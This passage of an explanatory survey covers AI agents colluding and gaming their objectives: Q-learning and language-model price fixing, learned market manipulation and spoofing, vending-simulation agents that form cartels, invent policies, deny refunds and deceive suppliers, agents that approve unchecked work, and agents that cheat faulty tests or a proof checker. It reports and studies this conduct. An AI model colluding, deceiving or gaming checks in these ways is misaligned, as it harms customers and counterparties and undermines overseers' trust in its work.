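To find out what kept prices up, Calvano and colleagues waited until the sellers had settled and then forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other seller responded by cutting its own price, for example from 1.78 to about 1.54. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the seller forced to cut its price lost more than it gained from the cut.

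The profits in the table show why retaliation can work. A earns an extra 7.4 by cutting its price from 1.92 to 1.66. If both sellers charge the competitive price of 1.47 in the next period, A earns 11.5 less than it would have at the high price, or about 10.9 after discounting, which is more than it gained from the cut.

Two further tests fitted this explanation. Sellers with no memory of past prices, which therefore couldn't punish a cut, made only modest extra profits. Sellers that gave little weight to future profits also priced more competitively, with a profit gain of 16 per cent when δ was 0.35. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the sellers had learned to collude in the economist's sense, which requires both high prices and a scheme that rewards them and punishes cuts.

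### Collusion or incomplete learning

Critics have proposed that the sellers never discovered that undercutting would be profitable. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) calls high prices "genuine" collusion when they rest on punishment and "spurious" collusion when they rest on this kind of ignorance. The difference matters to regulators because better algorithms would sustain genuine collusion at least as well, but might compete away the spurious kind.

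An ordinary Q-learning seller updates only its estimate for the price it charged. When both sellers charge 1.92, A learns that it earned 33.8, but not that it could have earned 41.2 at 1.66. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes studies that gave sellers more information. Sellers told only that demand falls as price rises colluded much less. In one formal model, sellers that updated their estimates for every price at once, including those they hadn't charged, didn't collude at all. *Learning to Charge More* proves that Q-learning sellers with limited experimentation can lock in high prices, gives a minimum probability that they will, and classes the lock-in as spurious.

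The most direct challenge to the punishment story is an audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the same market and reproduced the original pattern. A forced cut led the rival to cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and the cut didn't pay in 92 per cent of them. They then switched learning off and tested what each seller would do in other circumstances:

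- **A forced price rise.** When one seller moved up to the monopoly price, its rival cut its own price in 960 pairs, much as it did after an undercut. Epivent and Lambin had already found this.
- **A rival that really punishes.** The sellers met a scripted opponent that started at a high price and would switch to the competitive price for good after any undercut. Within four periods, 77 per cent of them had undercut it.
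- **A new partner.** Sellers from different training runs priced only 13 per cent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, compared with 67 per cent among original partners.
- **The best possible reply.** They computed the most profitable plan against each seller's fixed strategy. Following it would have raised the partner's discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average.

Calvano and colleagues had earlier also swapped partners, but let the agents keep learning. The profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 per cent and then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. Changing a rival's software could therefore disrupt high prices for a while, though the sellers may learn to raise them again.

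The two groups also disagree about what a shared finding means. In 92 per cent of the original sessions, the sellers returned to their usual prices from any of the 225 starting situations. Calvano and colleagues took this as evidence that sellers had learned to restart cooperation after a disturbance. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found nearly the same share, 89 per cent, but argue that if sellers return to the same prices from every starting situation, their return after an undercut is not evidence of punishment. Even pairs of randomly filled Q-tables returned 70 per cent of the time, though they took almost three times as long.

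Calvano and colleagues partly answered this in 2020. After a small forced price cut, both sellers lowered their prices further before raising them again. If prices were merely drifting back to their resting point, there would be no obvious reason for them to move further away first. In a later paper, they again classed the collusion as genuine, citing the response to price cuts and the effect of the discount factor. The similar response to price rises weakens the first argument, although a genuine punishment scheme could react to any departure from the usual price.

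The two studies are harder to reconcile on how often the sellers were already doing their best. The 2020 study reported that in about half its sessions, neither seller could improve on its strategy along the usual path of prices. The audit found only one such pair in 1,024. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe that the earlier check considered a single price change followed by a return to the learned strategy. A seller might lose from a single cut but gain from a longer plan, such as undercutting its rival repeatedly while the rival's price recovers. Training may also explain some of the difference, since the audit gave every pair a fixed two million periods. When they trained five pairs by the original stopping rule, the available gain shrank to 10.4 per cent. Five pairs are too few to show how much of the remaining gain more careful training would remove.

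The evidence now suggests that the sellers are gaming the market, but that most have also failed to learn. Both earn more than they would at competitive prices, yet most could have earned still more by responding differently to their rival's strategy. We can infer little from a clever seller exploiting a fixed rival about what happens when two clever sellers adapt to each other. They might also reach high prices, but through more stable strategies.

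### Language models that set prices

Pricing agents that need hundreds of thousands of periods of practice are of limited use to a shop, but language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put pairs of them in the same market for 300 periods. Each model received up to 100 periods of past prices, along with its own sales and profits, and wrote notes to itself for the next period. It wasn't told the demand formula or that its rival was a computer, and the two had no chat channel.

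The instructions told each model to maximise long-run profit and said nothing about cooperating. Fish and colleagues tried two versions. One added a warning against actions that undermine profitability. The other mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually brings more sales. GPT-4 priced above the competitive level with both, in 21 runs of each:

| Model and instructions | Average price | Average profit per seller |
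|---|---|---|
| Competitive level | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4, reminder about undercutting | 1.69 | 28.6 |
| GPT-5.2, warning about profitability | 1.79 | 27.2 |
| Monopoly level | 1.92 | 33.8 |

With the warning about profitability, GPT-4 came close to monopoly profits and sometimes charged more than a monopolist would. Fish and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 with the same warning in February 2026, and it earned about 43 per cent of the possible extra profit. It was less effective than GPT-4 at keeping prices high, but buyers still paid well above the competitive price.

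When asked directly, models given the warning also answered that a lower price would usually bring more sales, so knowledge of demand doesn't explain the effect of the wording. Telling GPT-4 that early profits were better than later ones should make collusion harder to sustain, but the average price stayed almost unchanged at 1.685. After that instruction, the models mentioned price wars more often in their notes, possibly because it drew their attention to the future.

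Fish and colleagues suspected that fear of price wars was part of the cause, and tested this by editing the models' notes. They rewound a run to an early period, replaced one model's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes and let it choose again. Over 3,024 trials, prices were 0.039 higher on average than in the original runs. A sentence in favour of undercutting lowered them by 0.038. Both versions erased the other notes, so the erasure alone can't explain why prices rose in one and fell in the other. The effects are small compared with the monopoly mark-up of 0.92, and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the models' plans used the phrase "price war" or "pricing war".

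There is weaker evidence that the models punished price cuts. With the warning about profitability, a cut of 0.10 by one seller was followed, on average, by a cut of about 0.01 by the other in the next period. If seller A undercut a monopoly price by 0.26 for one period and then returned to it, A would gain 7.4 and, on these averages, lose less than 3 in total from its rival's response. A model might respond more strongly to a sudden large cut than to everyday changes, but the average retaliation is too small to deter undercutting. The models may avoid cutting prices because they predict a price war that their rival wouldn't start.

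The wording of instructions also mattered in auctions where two models bid for an item worth the same to both. Competition should push bids up to the full value. When the instructions included a reminder that lower bids mean higher profits, each model kept an average of 11.5 per cent of the item's value, leaving the auctioneer about 77 per cent. With a reminder that higher bids win more often, each kept only 0.6 per cent.

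A merchant could set this in motion without intending to fix prices. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them into collusion, it said it wouldn't. Firms can also avoid competing without charging a common price. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which language-model firms that chose how much of several goods to produce divided the markets between them, again without exchanging messages. Models that can write to one another have also negotiated cartels openly.

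### Marketplace rules that favour cheap sellers

An online marketplace can't usually rewrite its sellers' rewards, but it decides which products buyers see. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies rules that steer buyers towards some sellers. The simplest rule shows the cheaper sellers to more buyers, so a price cut brings a larger reward. In theory this can help buyers a lot, even if the sellers are infinitely patient and want to collude.

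In simulations, the simple approach wasn't always enough, because sellers could take turns offering the lower price. Suppose the marketplace in the earlier example shows only the cheaper of the two products. One seller could charge 1.80 while the other charges slightly more and sells nothing, and then they could swap. The table compares this with other outcomes, again per 100 potential buyers. Consumer surplus is the value buyers get beyond what they pay.

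| Marketplace rule and sellers' behaviour | Price paid | Average profit per seller | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show both; sellers compete | 1.47 | 22.3 | 71.5 |
| Show both; sellers charge the monopoly price | 1.92 | 33.8 | 32.7 |
| Show the cheaper; sellers compete | just above 1 | about 0 | about 100 |
| Show the cheaper; sellers take turns | 1.80 | 27.6 | 29.3 |

Buyers gain a great deal if the rule works. But if the sellers learn to take turns, buyers end up worse off than they would be paying the monopoly price with both products on display, because the lower price does not make up for the lost choice. The sellers then earn more than they did under ordinary competition.

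Johnson and colleagues found that achieving the gains may require rules that also consider past prices and don't treat all sellers alike. Such rules disrupted the sellers' ability to take turns winning demand and divide the profits, and prices fell. For example, a marketplace could keep favouring whichever seller was cheapest last time, so a seller that gave up its turn couldn't count on getting it back.

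Buyers still lose variety under rules that show them a single seller. Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, looked for rules that keep every seller visible. Their marketplace sets a maximum price and hides any seller who charges more. They prove that a maximum just above cost produces a single equilibrium, in which every seller charges no more than the maximum and so stays visible. In the example market, this would raise consumer surplus to nearly 118.

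A fixed maximum price causes problems when costs change. If the maximum is 1.05 and the cost of production rises from 1 to 1.10, every seller must either sell at a loss or be hidden from buyers. Brero and colleagues therefore trained a second learning agent to set the maximum in response to current prices. Training repeats two phases. In the first, the sellers learn under the marketplace's rule while the marketplace receives no reward. In the second, the sellers stop learning and the marketplace receives the consumer surplus that their prices produce. A rule that offers sellers early gains but then lets them settle into collusion brings the marketplace little reward, because only the prices they settle on count.

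Brero and colleagues report that the learned rules outperformed the earlier hand-written ones and kept working when sellers' costs changed. Under threshold rules, the Q-learning sellers settled at the competitive equilibrium. The marketplace didn't need access to the sellers' private estimates during training, which no real marketplace would have.

Consumer surplus is still a proxy. A price just above the cost of each unit leaves little to pay for a warehouse or for developing the next product. The simulated sellers can't leave the market, so the marketplace faces no consequences for setting terms that would drive them out. A real marketplace that earns commission on sales may also not want prices this low. A learning regulator may not help at all. Brero and colleagues mention Abada and Lambin's attempt to restrain learning sellers in an electricity market, which left welfare lower than the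 collusion had.

### Traders that discover manipulation

In financial markets, a profit-seeking agent can also defeat the designer's aim because its own orders move the prices at which everyone trades. In *Can an AI Perform Market Manipulation at Its Own Discretion?* (2020), Takanobu Mizuta searched for profitable trading strategies in a simulated market using a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the strategies that score best. The best strategy it found was market manipulation, although nothing in the reward referred to it.

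An agent can also manipulate a market to profit from a contract held outside it. Many financial contracts pay out according to a benchmark, an official figure that may be calculated from recent trades. In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (2023), Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman used deep reinforcement learning to train one trader that held such a contract. The trader accepted worse results in the market to shift the benchmark, and its gain on the contract more than covered the loss. An exchange that looked only at trading profits would see an unsuccessful trader with no apparent motive for manipulation. The people on the other side of the contract lose money, though they may never have traded in that market.

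The obvious fix is to penalise behaviour that looks like manipulation, as David Byrd did in *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022). Spoofing means placing orders with no intention of trading, to give others a false impression of supply or demand. Byrd first trained a program to recognise the activity of a hand-written spoofer. An agent rewarded only for profit then learned to spoof on its own. When Byrd used the recogniser to reduce the agent's reward for similar behaviour, the agent switched to other trading that was profitable, but less so than spoofing.

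That is a good result, but the penalty falls only on what the recogniser has learned to flag, so an agent can avoid it either by trading honestly or by misleading others in an unfamiliar way. More training makes unfamiliar deception more likely if it earns more than honest trading. Checking the agent's orders with the same recogniser wouldn't reveal which of the two it had learned. A designer could instead measure whether prices tend to move in the agent's favour after its orders and then reverse, which would be suspicious whatever the orders looked like.

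### Informed traders that hold back, or move together

Suppose a few traders learn, before the rest of the market, that a share trading at 100 is worth 110. Each can profit by buying, but every purchase pushes the price closer to 110 and leaves less profit for the others. If they all buy cautiously, each earns more, but everyone else trades at a price that reflects less of the informed traders' knowledge.

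Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that traders using reinforcement learning can sustain this restraint without agreement, communication or intent. They do so through one of two mechanisms, depending on how much prices move for unrelated reasons. Goldstein (2026), in a presentation for a European Central Bank forum, calls these mechanisms "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity".

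When there is little noise, an unusual price suggests that somebody has traded too much, and the others can respond by trading aggressively. This resembles the punishment that Calvano and colleagues described. When there is a lot of noise, the traders can't tell whether somebody has traded too much, and the restraint comes from a bias in learning. Suppose aggressive trading earns either 12 or −8 with equal chances, an average of 2, while caution always earns 1. An agent that loses once or twice early on will lower its estimate of aggressive trading and stop trying it, so the estimate stays too low. An agent that is lucky early on keeps trading aggressively and soon corrects its estimate. Over time, more agents end up too cautious than too bold.

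Both mechanisms occur in one model, so the dispute over pricing agents has no single answer here. Goldstein notes that in either case trading becomes harder and prices carry less information. A regulator that looked for signs of retaliation would miss the second mechanism.

These traders react to what has just happened. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, by the same group, considers agents that also plan how today's trades will change tomorrow's market. The model adds investors who buy because prices have risen, and arbitrageurs who would normally correct a wrong price but have limited means to do so. Informed traders can then buy heavily at the same time, wait for the trend-followers to push the price up further, and sell to them. This creates a bubble, followed by a fall that resembles a crash. Knowledge at Wharton reported the research in October 2026 in *How AI Planning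 Could Create Financial Market Fragility*.

The informed traders in the earlier study profited by letting the price reflect too little of what they knew, while the planning agents profit by driving the price past what they know the share is worth. Both strategies earn the profit that the agents are rewarded for. The second strategy depends on having trend-followers to sell to and on arbitrageurs being too constrained to step in, so how far it would carry over to a real market depends on how common trend-followers are and how much money arbitrageurs can commit.

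## Language-model agents that can talk to each other, from 2024

Fish and colleagues' pricing models kept prices high without communicating. Agents that can write to each other can also propose a price, promise to keep to it and threaten anyone who doesn't. *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* describes eight-round auctions in which language models could send one another messages. All the models tested used the messages to negotiate and enforce price floors, although no prompt suggested it. The floors removed most of the competition that an auction depends on.

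### A simulated year in business

The Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* describes a 2026 working paper by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School. They worked with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in realistic business operations. Each of 20 commercial models received $500, a few snacks and drinks, and a simulated year to make as much profit as it could from a vending machine. The agents had to find suppliers, negotiate wholesale prices, set their own prices and answer complaints. Some worked alone, while others shared a market in groups of four and could email their rivals. They had no instructions either to break rules or to avoid breaking them.

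Agents refused refunds by calling defects normal variation, cited company policies they had made up, and fixed prices with competitors. Three agents formed a cartel they named the Bay Street Triumvirate. It collapsed when one member found another charging less than the agreed price and called this a "declaration of war". Agents could agree on a price more easily by talking, but they still had a reason to undercut it.

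The researchers also charged each agent $2 a day plus a fee for tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so thinking cost money. In their reasoning logs, the agents went from weighing each refund request to dismissing most of them, often without reviewing them.

A small calculation suggests why. If a customer asks for $2 and a careful review costs 5 cents in tokens, an agent that reviews the claim loses $2.05 if the claim is valid and it pays, or 5 cents if the claim is invalid. Ignoring the email costs nothing. Without the fee, an agent would still gain by refusing valid refunds, but reading the claims would be free. The fee made computing a realistic business expense, but the reward included nothing for deciding correctly, so the cheapest policy was to ignore the emails. Comparing runs with and without the fee would show how much of the change it caused.

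### Price floors in the Arena

Andon Labs runs two versions of its vending-machine test. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a machine alone, and its score is its average final balance. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and compete for the same customers, so balances from the two versions aren't comparable. In September 2026, GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 alone and $10,530 in the Arena.

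The Arena's instructions also differ. *Andon Labs*, a summary of the company's work for Anthropic, quotes a prompt in which agents were told that they were competing and that the less profitable ones would be shut down. Under such a prompt, an agent's rank is what matters, and a price agreement that raises everyone's profit by the same amount doesn't change anyone's rank. An agent moves ahead if it persuades its rivals to keep prices up and then undercuts them.

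The business magazine Inc. Russia reports on a July 2026 game in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 sold drinks that cost $1.50 a bottle wholesale. Sol proposed that nobody charge less than $2.15. Once the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day Opus also charged $2.14.

Customers in the Arena nearly always choose the cheapest option. If they buy 90 bottles a day and split evenly between machines with the same price, the daily profits are:

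| Prices | Sol | Opus | Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|
| All charge $2.15 | $19.50 | $19.50 | $19.50 |
| Sol charges $2.14 | $57.60 | $0 | $0 |
| Sol and Opus charge $2.14 | $28.80 | $28.80 | $0 |

The cut costs Sol a penny a bottle and nearly triples its profit. Even after Opus matches it, both earn more than they did under the agreement, at Kimi's expense.

Sol then reported Opus to the simulation's management and asked for a fine or disqualification, although Sol itself had broken the agreement first. Agents could report one another, but management never intervened. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), every report received the same automatic reply, that it "may or may not be acted upon". Reports therefore couldn't deter an agent that had worked out that management never acted on them.

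Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena runs and broke 11 agreements, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi. The news site TechFeed reports that Opus abandoned one agreement with Kimi and didn't tell it for a week, while both of Kimi's rivals undercut its prices. Opus also offered competitors wholesale discounts if they charged the retail prices it wanted.

Over the six runs, Opus paid customers $8.54 in refunds, while Sol paid $655 and still won. Sol's refunds averaged about $109 a run, which is little for a business with a balance in the thousands, so Opus gained only slightly by ignoring its customers. The reward gave Opus no reason to give up even that small gain. Opus's often-quoted record of $11,182 came from the solo test, although TechRepublic presents it as a competitive result.

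### Models that colluded less

The same instructions didn't produce a cartel with every model. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than earlier Claude models and used none of their other deceptive tactics. In one run, however, it still raised its main drink prices by about 34 per cent after reaching an agreement with rivals, and it threatened them with a price war if they left the agreed price. When it refused to join a cartel, the reason seemed to be the risk of punishment, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had given ethical reasons.

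In June, Andon Labs put Opus 4.8 in the Arena with GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) says that Fable 5 started every cartel in the five runs, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations, and GPT-5.5 never did. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. This difference is only suggestive, because two equally collusive models would differ by at least that much about one time in ten. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, and a larger share of its emails concerned coordination.

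Fable 5 started cartels but finished last of the three, and the results don't establish that it earned more by colluding than it would have by competing. Showing that the cartels were gaming in the strict sense would require comparing its balance with that of the same model under a ban on price agreements. Ignoring a refund is a clearer case of gaming, because the agent keeps the money and the simulation seems not to have penalized it.

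By September, collusion had disappeared from the runs in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), but all three models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories and disputed terms it had agreed to, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments. A designer who tracked only price agreements would have seen a large improvement, even though little had improved for the suppliers, who were outside the group of competing agents.

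### Did the agents only do as they were told?

The agents were instructed only to make money, and nothing in the Harvard prompts prohibited a cartel. That is a fair defence of the models, but it doesn't help the designer, because an agent can game its objective without disobeying. The boat in CoastRunners also did exactly what it was rewarded for. One possible remedy is to write the missing limits into the instructions. TechRepublic mentions one piece of evidence for this, a test of AI managers in which an explicit instruction not to coerce anyone reduced the worst behaviour in every model.

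The models' own reasoning weakens the defence somewhat. Fable 5 described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but later in the same run considered proposing it as "market stabilization". Opus 5 noted in its reasoning that fixing prices could break US competition law, but went on to propose price floors. Neither model needed a new rule to identify the problem, though a rule in their instructions might have influenced them more.

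*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) removed the instruction to maximise and offered models secret tools that would give them an advantage in two four-player games, a card game of bluffing and a text version of Cleanup. One tool was a private channel to one other player, and the other was a private set of hints for the pair. The offer described the tool as secret and unfair to everyone else, and agents could refuse it without penalty. Both games were meant to be played on equal terms, but ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98 per cent of the time.

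Zeng and Rudzicz then deleted the instructions to maximise points and survival. All eight open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, answered as before. GPT-4.1 still always accepted the private channel, but its acceptance of the hints fell from 100 to 14 per cent. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance fell to 24 per cent for the hints and 68 per cent for the channel. The instruction to maximise therefore explains only part of the behaviour, and only in some models.

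The wording of the offer affected even the two models that had refused. When the offer didn't mention unfairness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always accepted the channel and took the hints about half the time. It had also refused openly fair tools that every player could use, so its earlier refusals weren't a judgment about fairness. In games between smaller models, pairs with a secret tool worked against the other players, which created lasting gaps between the players' scores.

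The vending agents also often identified the test as a simulation in which nobody real would lose money. In one case, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Inc. Russia reports that the researchers acknowledged this, and that the test provides separate observations more than a firm basis for ranking models. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, responded that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has shown that current models can.

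Awareness of the simulation can also make a model behave better than it otherwise would. Opus 4.8 wrote about which punishments the simulation might contain, and declined to join one cartel because it was "probably against the rules". The same model could therefore behave better or worse with real customers than in a simulated business. Results also differ between simulations. TechFeed points out that Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models only days before Andon Labs published the Arena results.

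### Free riding in public-goods games

Agents can also hurt their group without any agreement between them. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had language models play a repeated public-goods game, the common-pot game that Fehr and Schmidt discussed. The models could spend points to reward or punish others. Some conventional models kept cooperation high, but reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 series, which work through a problem at length before answering, struggled to cooperate.

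In a single round without punishment, a model that contributes nothing is free riding, and the reward is at fault for making that the best choice. When rounds repeat and models can punish each other, contributing earns more if a free rider would lose more to punishment than it saves. A model that still withholds in that case has failed to learn. The result is a reason not to assume that better reasoning will make a group more cooperative, since a model that reasons well about its own payoff may start free riding sooner.

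### Approving work that nobody has checked

Many agents have to check each other's work, and they may approve it too easily. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) uses a set-up from earlier work in which two agents each examine a piece of code and report whether it has a bug. They exchange evidence and then accept or reject each other's reports. An agent is allowed to accept a report only after seeing its partner's complete log. But the logs run to thousands of characters, and the channel carries only two rounds of 200 characters each, so an agent that follows the rule has to reject.

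The reward favours accepting a partner's work without full evidence, which the rule is meant to prevent. It pays 10 points for each verdict that matches whether the partner did the task correctly, and usually the partner did. Agents without a shared history began by rejecting each other's summaries, but after some rewarded episodes, most pairs accepted them. This was gaming, because accepting earned more than following the rule and defeated the rule's aim.

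Cahyono saved the history of each pair once both agents had accepted in two episodes, then resumed it with one thing changed. There were 15 histories for each of three models. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted:

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; the reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
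| Unexplained penalty of 10 points | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most pairs kept accepting after the reward ended. Their memory of the earlier episodes seems to have sustained the habit, since wiping that memory ended it in every case. Deleting only part of the memory, such as the past chat, usually didn't.

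The unexplained penalty had no statistically significant effect, perhaps partly because it was too small. Suppose 90 per cent of the work is correct and a wrong verdict earns nothing. Without the penalty, accepting earns 9 points on average and rejecting earns 1. With it, accepting earns −1 and rejecting still earns 1. Rejecting is then better by only 2 points, and the agents had just four episodes to notice that their scores had dropped. Agents that kept accepting were no longer gaming the reward; they had failed to learn that rejecting now earned more. A message that named the violation had a large effect on GPT-6-Luna and a small effect on the others.

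Replacing one agent did not stop its partner from accepting unverified work. With the reward stopped, the remaining agent still did so in 56 to 99 per cent of its verdicts, depending on the model, while the newcomer never did. With the reward running, pairs returned to mutual acceptance, and for two of the three models they did so within five episodes more often than pairs of new agents. Q-learning sellers lost most of their extra profit when they met a new partner, because each had adapted to one rival's behaviour. The language-model agents had instead learned that a summary is good enough, which they could apply with any partner.

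Apart from wiping memory, Cahyono's most effective change was repairing the channel so that complete logs fitted. Cahyono then planted faulty work to test whether the agents would use the logs. GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek agents with a history of easy approval accepted none of 45 faulty pieces each, and Gemini agents accepted 2 of 45.

This repair worked partly by making acceptance legitimate again, since an agent with a full log may accept. But it shows that the agents hadn't given up on checking. They had bent a rule that made useful work impossible, and they followed it once they could, so "collusion" is a strong word for what they did. An operator who responded with penalties or replacements would have been blaming the agents for a fault in the channel.

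### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Honest work also couldn't succeed in Vaid's 17 preregistered experiments, which used 20,111 agents. The agents wrote programs for problems in which one test was faulty, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code merely to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. Agents in a team could read a record of one another's submissions, each labeled as accepted or not accepted by the system.

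A third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything. Vaid traced this to one sentence, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. The designer wanted correct code, but code could pass those tests without being correct. Of the 68 agents that worked alone and read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record and no such sentence.

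Rejecting a cheat didn't stop other agents from copying it. Most agents copied a cheat labelled "rejected", although fewer than copied one labelled "accepted". A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats in the record then cheated.

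Vaid offers two explanations. An accepted cheat may act as permission, which fits the effect of the labels and the agents' stated reasons. It also demonstrates a method that works, and a rejected cheat demonstrates the method just as well. If the second explanation is even partly right, a team that keeps failed cheats visible for openness is also showing agents how to cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent in the three rounds after its first cheat. Cheating was found in 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. When the planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share after three rounds was 12 per cent.

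Warnings worked less well once the system had accepted a cheat. After a single warning, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent copied an accepted one. A note in the record that the test was faulty cut copying from 86 to 44 per cent for GPT-4.1, but only from 95 to 81 per cent for GPT-5.6-Luna, the model used in most of the experiments.

How much the habit carries over to new work seems to depend on memory, as it did for Cahyono's pairs. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat were given a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70 per cent cheated again. The figure was 32 per cent for agents that had started with an empty record, and 39 per cent for fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

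One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never joined in the cheating and instead reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that how the models rank may depend on the setting, since another study found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Agents that report the cheats

*Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind saw both cheating and resistance to it in one group of 100 agents. The agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, worked on 71 mathematical problems and submitted proofs to an automatic checker. Their instructions required genuine proofs and prohibited attempts to bypass verification. Once the checker accepted a proof, the problem was closed to all other agents.

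The agents earned credit for proofs that the checker accepted, and the aim was to get genuine proofs. After the group had solved 37 problems, one agent found a way to make the checker accept a trivial statement in place of the real one. Accepted proofs went into a shared library, where other agents could study the trick. It spread in about 27 minutes, and the agents used it to close the remaining 34 problems.

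Only 14 per cent of the agents took part, including 5 per cent that had begun by following the rules, but the first-come rule gave this minority a large effect. An agent halfway through a real proof got nothing if another closed the problem with a false one, so each false proof reduced the reward available for honest work. Some agents responded by treating anything the checker accepted as allowed, regardless of the instructions.

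Another 24 per cent warned others or filed reports without being told to. One lost a difficult problem, found the trick in the library and stopped working until somebody restored the system's integrity. Another confirmed the flaw, published a warning and left. Several proposed sound fixes, such as having the checker compare what a proof established with the original problem.

None of this stopped the cheating. Agents couldn't remove a false proof, reopen a problem or penalise anyone, and nobody was reading the reports as they came in. When honest agents withdrew in protest, they left more of the problems to the cheats. The warnings didn't reach the remaining 62 per cent of agents, who never learned of the trick. In Vaid's teams, a warning could discourage agents from copying a cheat, but here the few that ignored the warnings were enough to close every problem.

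### Measuring what a coalition costs the group

A designer who reads agents' messages for signs of collusion can be wrong in both directions, because agents can plan to collude and not do it, or do it without saying so. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, therefore also measure what agents do. They use tasks such as sharing out software repairs, where a formula *F* gives the value to the group of every possible set of choices. A coalition *S* counts as collusive if its choices cost the group at least some amount Δ:

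F(reference choices) − F(choices of S, with everyone else at a baseline) ≥ Δ

Ideally, the reference is the best possible set of choices. Real agents seldom reach it, so Nakamura and colleagues allow the result of ordinary operation without collusion to be used instead. Suppose the best allocation of repairs is worth 20, a team normally achieves 17, and the same team achieves 13 after two members gain a private channel. The loss measured against the best allocation is 7, of which 3 is the team's usual error and 4 is due to the channel.

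Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models by opening such a channel between two agents whose instructions were entirely cooperative. Most models showed some tendency to favour the pair at the group's expense. The researchers also found "collusion on paper", in which agents agreed on a plan to collude but then often made choices that did not harm the group. In those cases, a monitor that read only the chat would have wrongly predicted harm to the group.

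The subtraction can't show why the group lost value. Two agents with a private channel might confuse each other, miss a public message and choose badly without trying to benefit themselves. Checking whether the pair gained from its choices helps to distinguish such mistakes from self-serving choices, and Nakamura and colleagues measure the coalition's advantage for this purpose.

The measure also works only if its formula includes everything the designer cares about. If *F* for the vending machines were the agents' combined profit, a cartel that raised every member's profit would score as excellent teamwork, and ignoring a refund would count as a gain.
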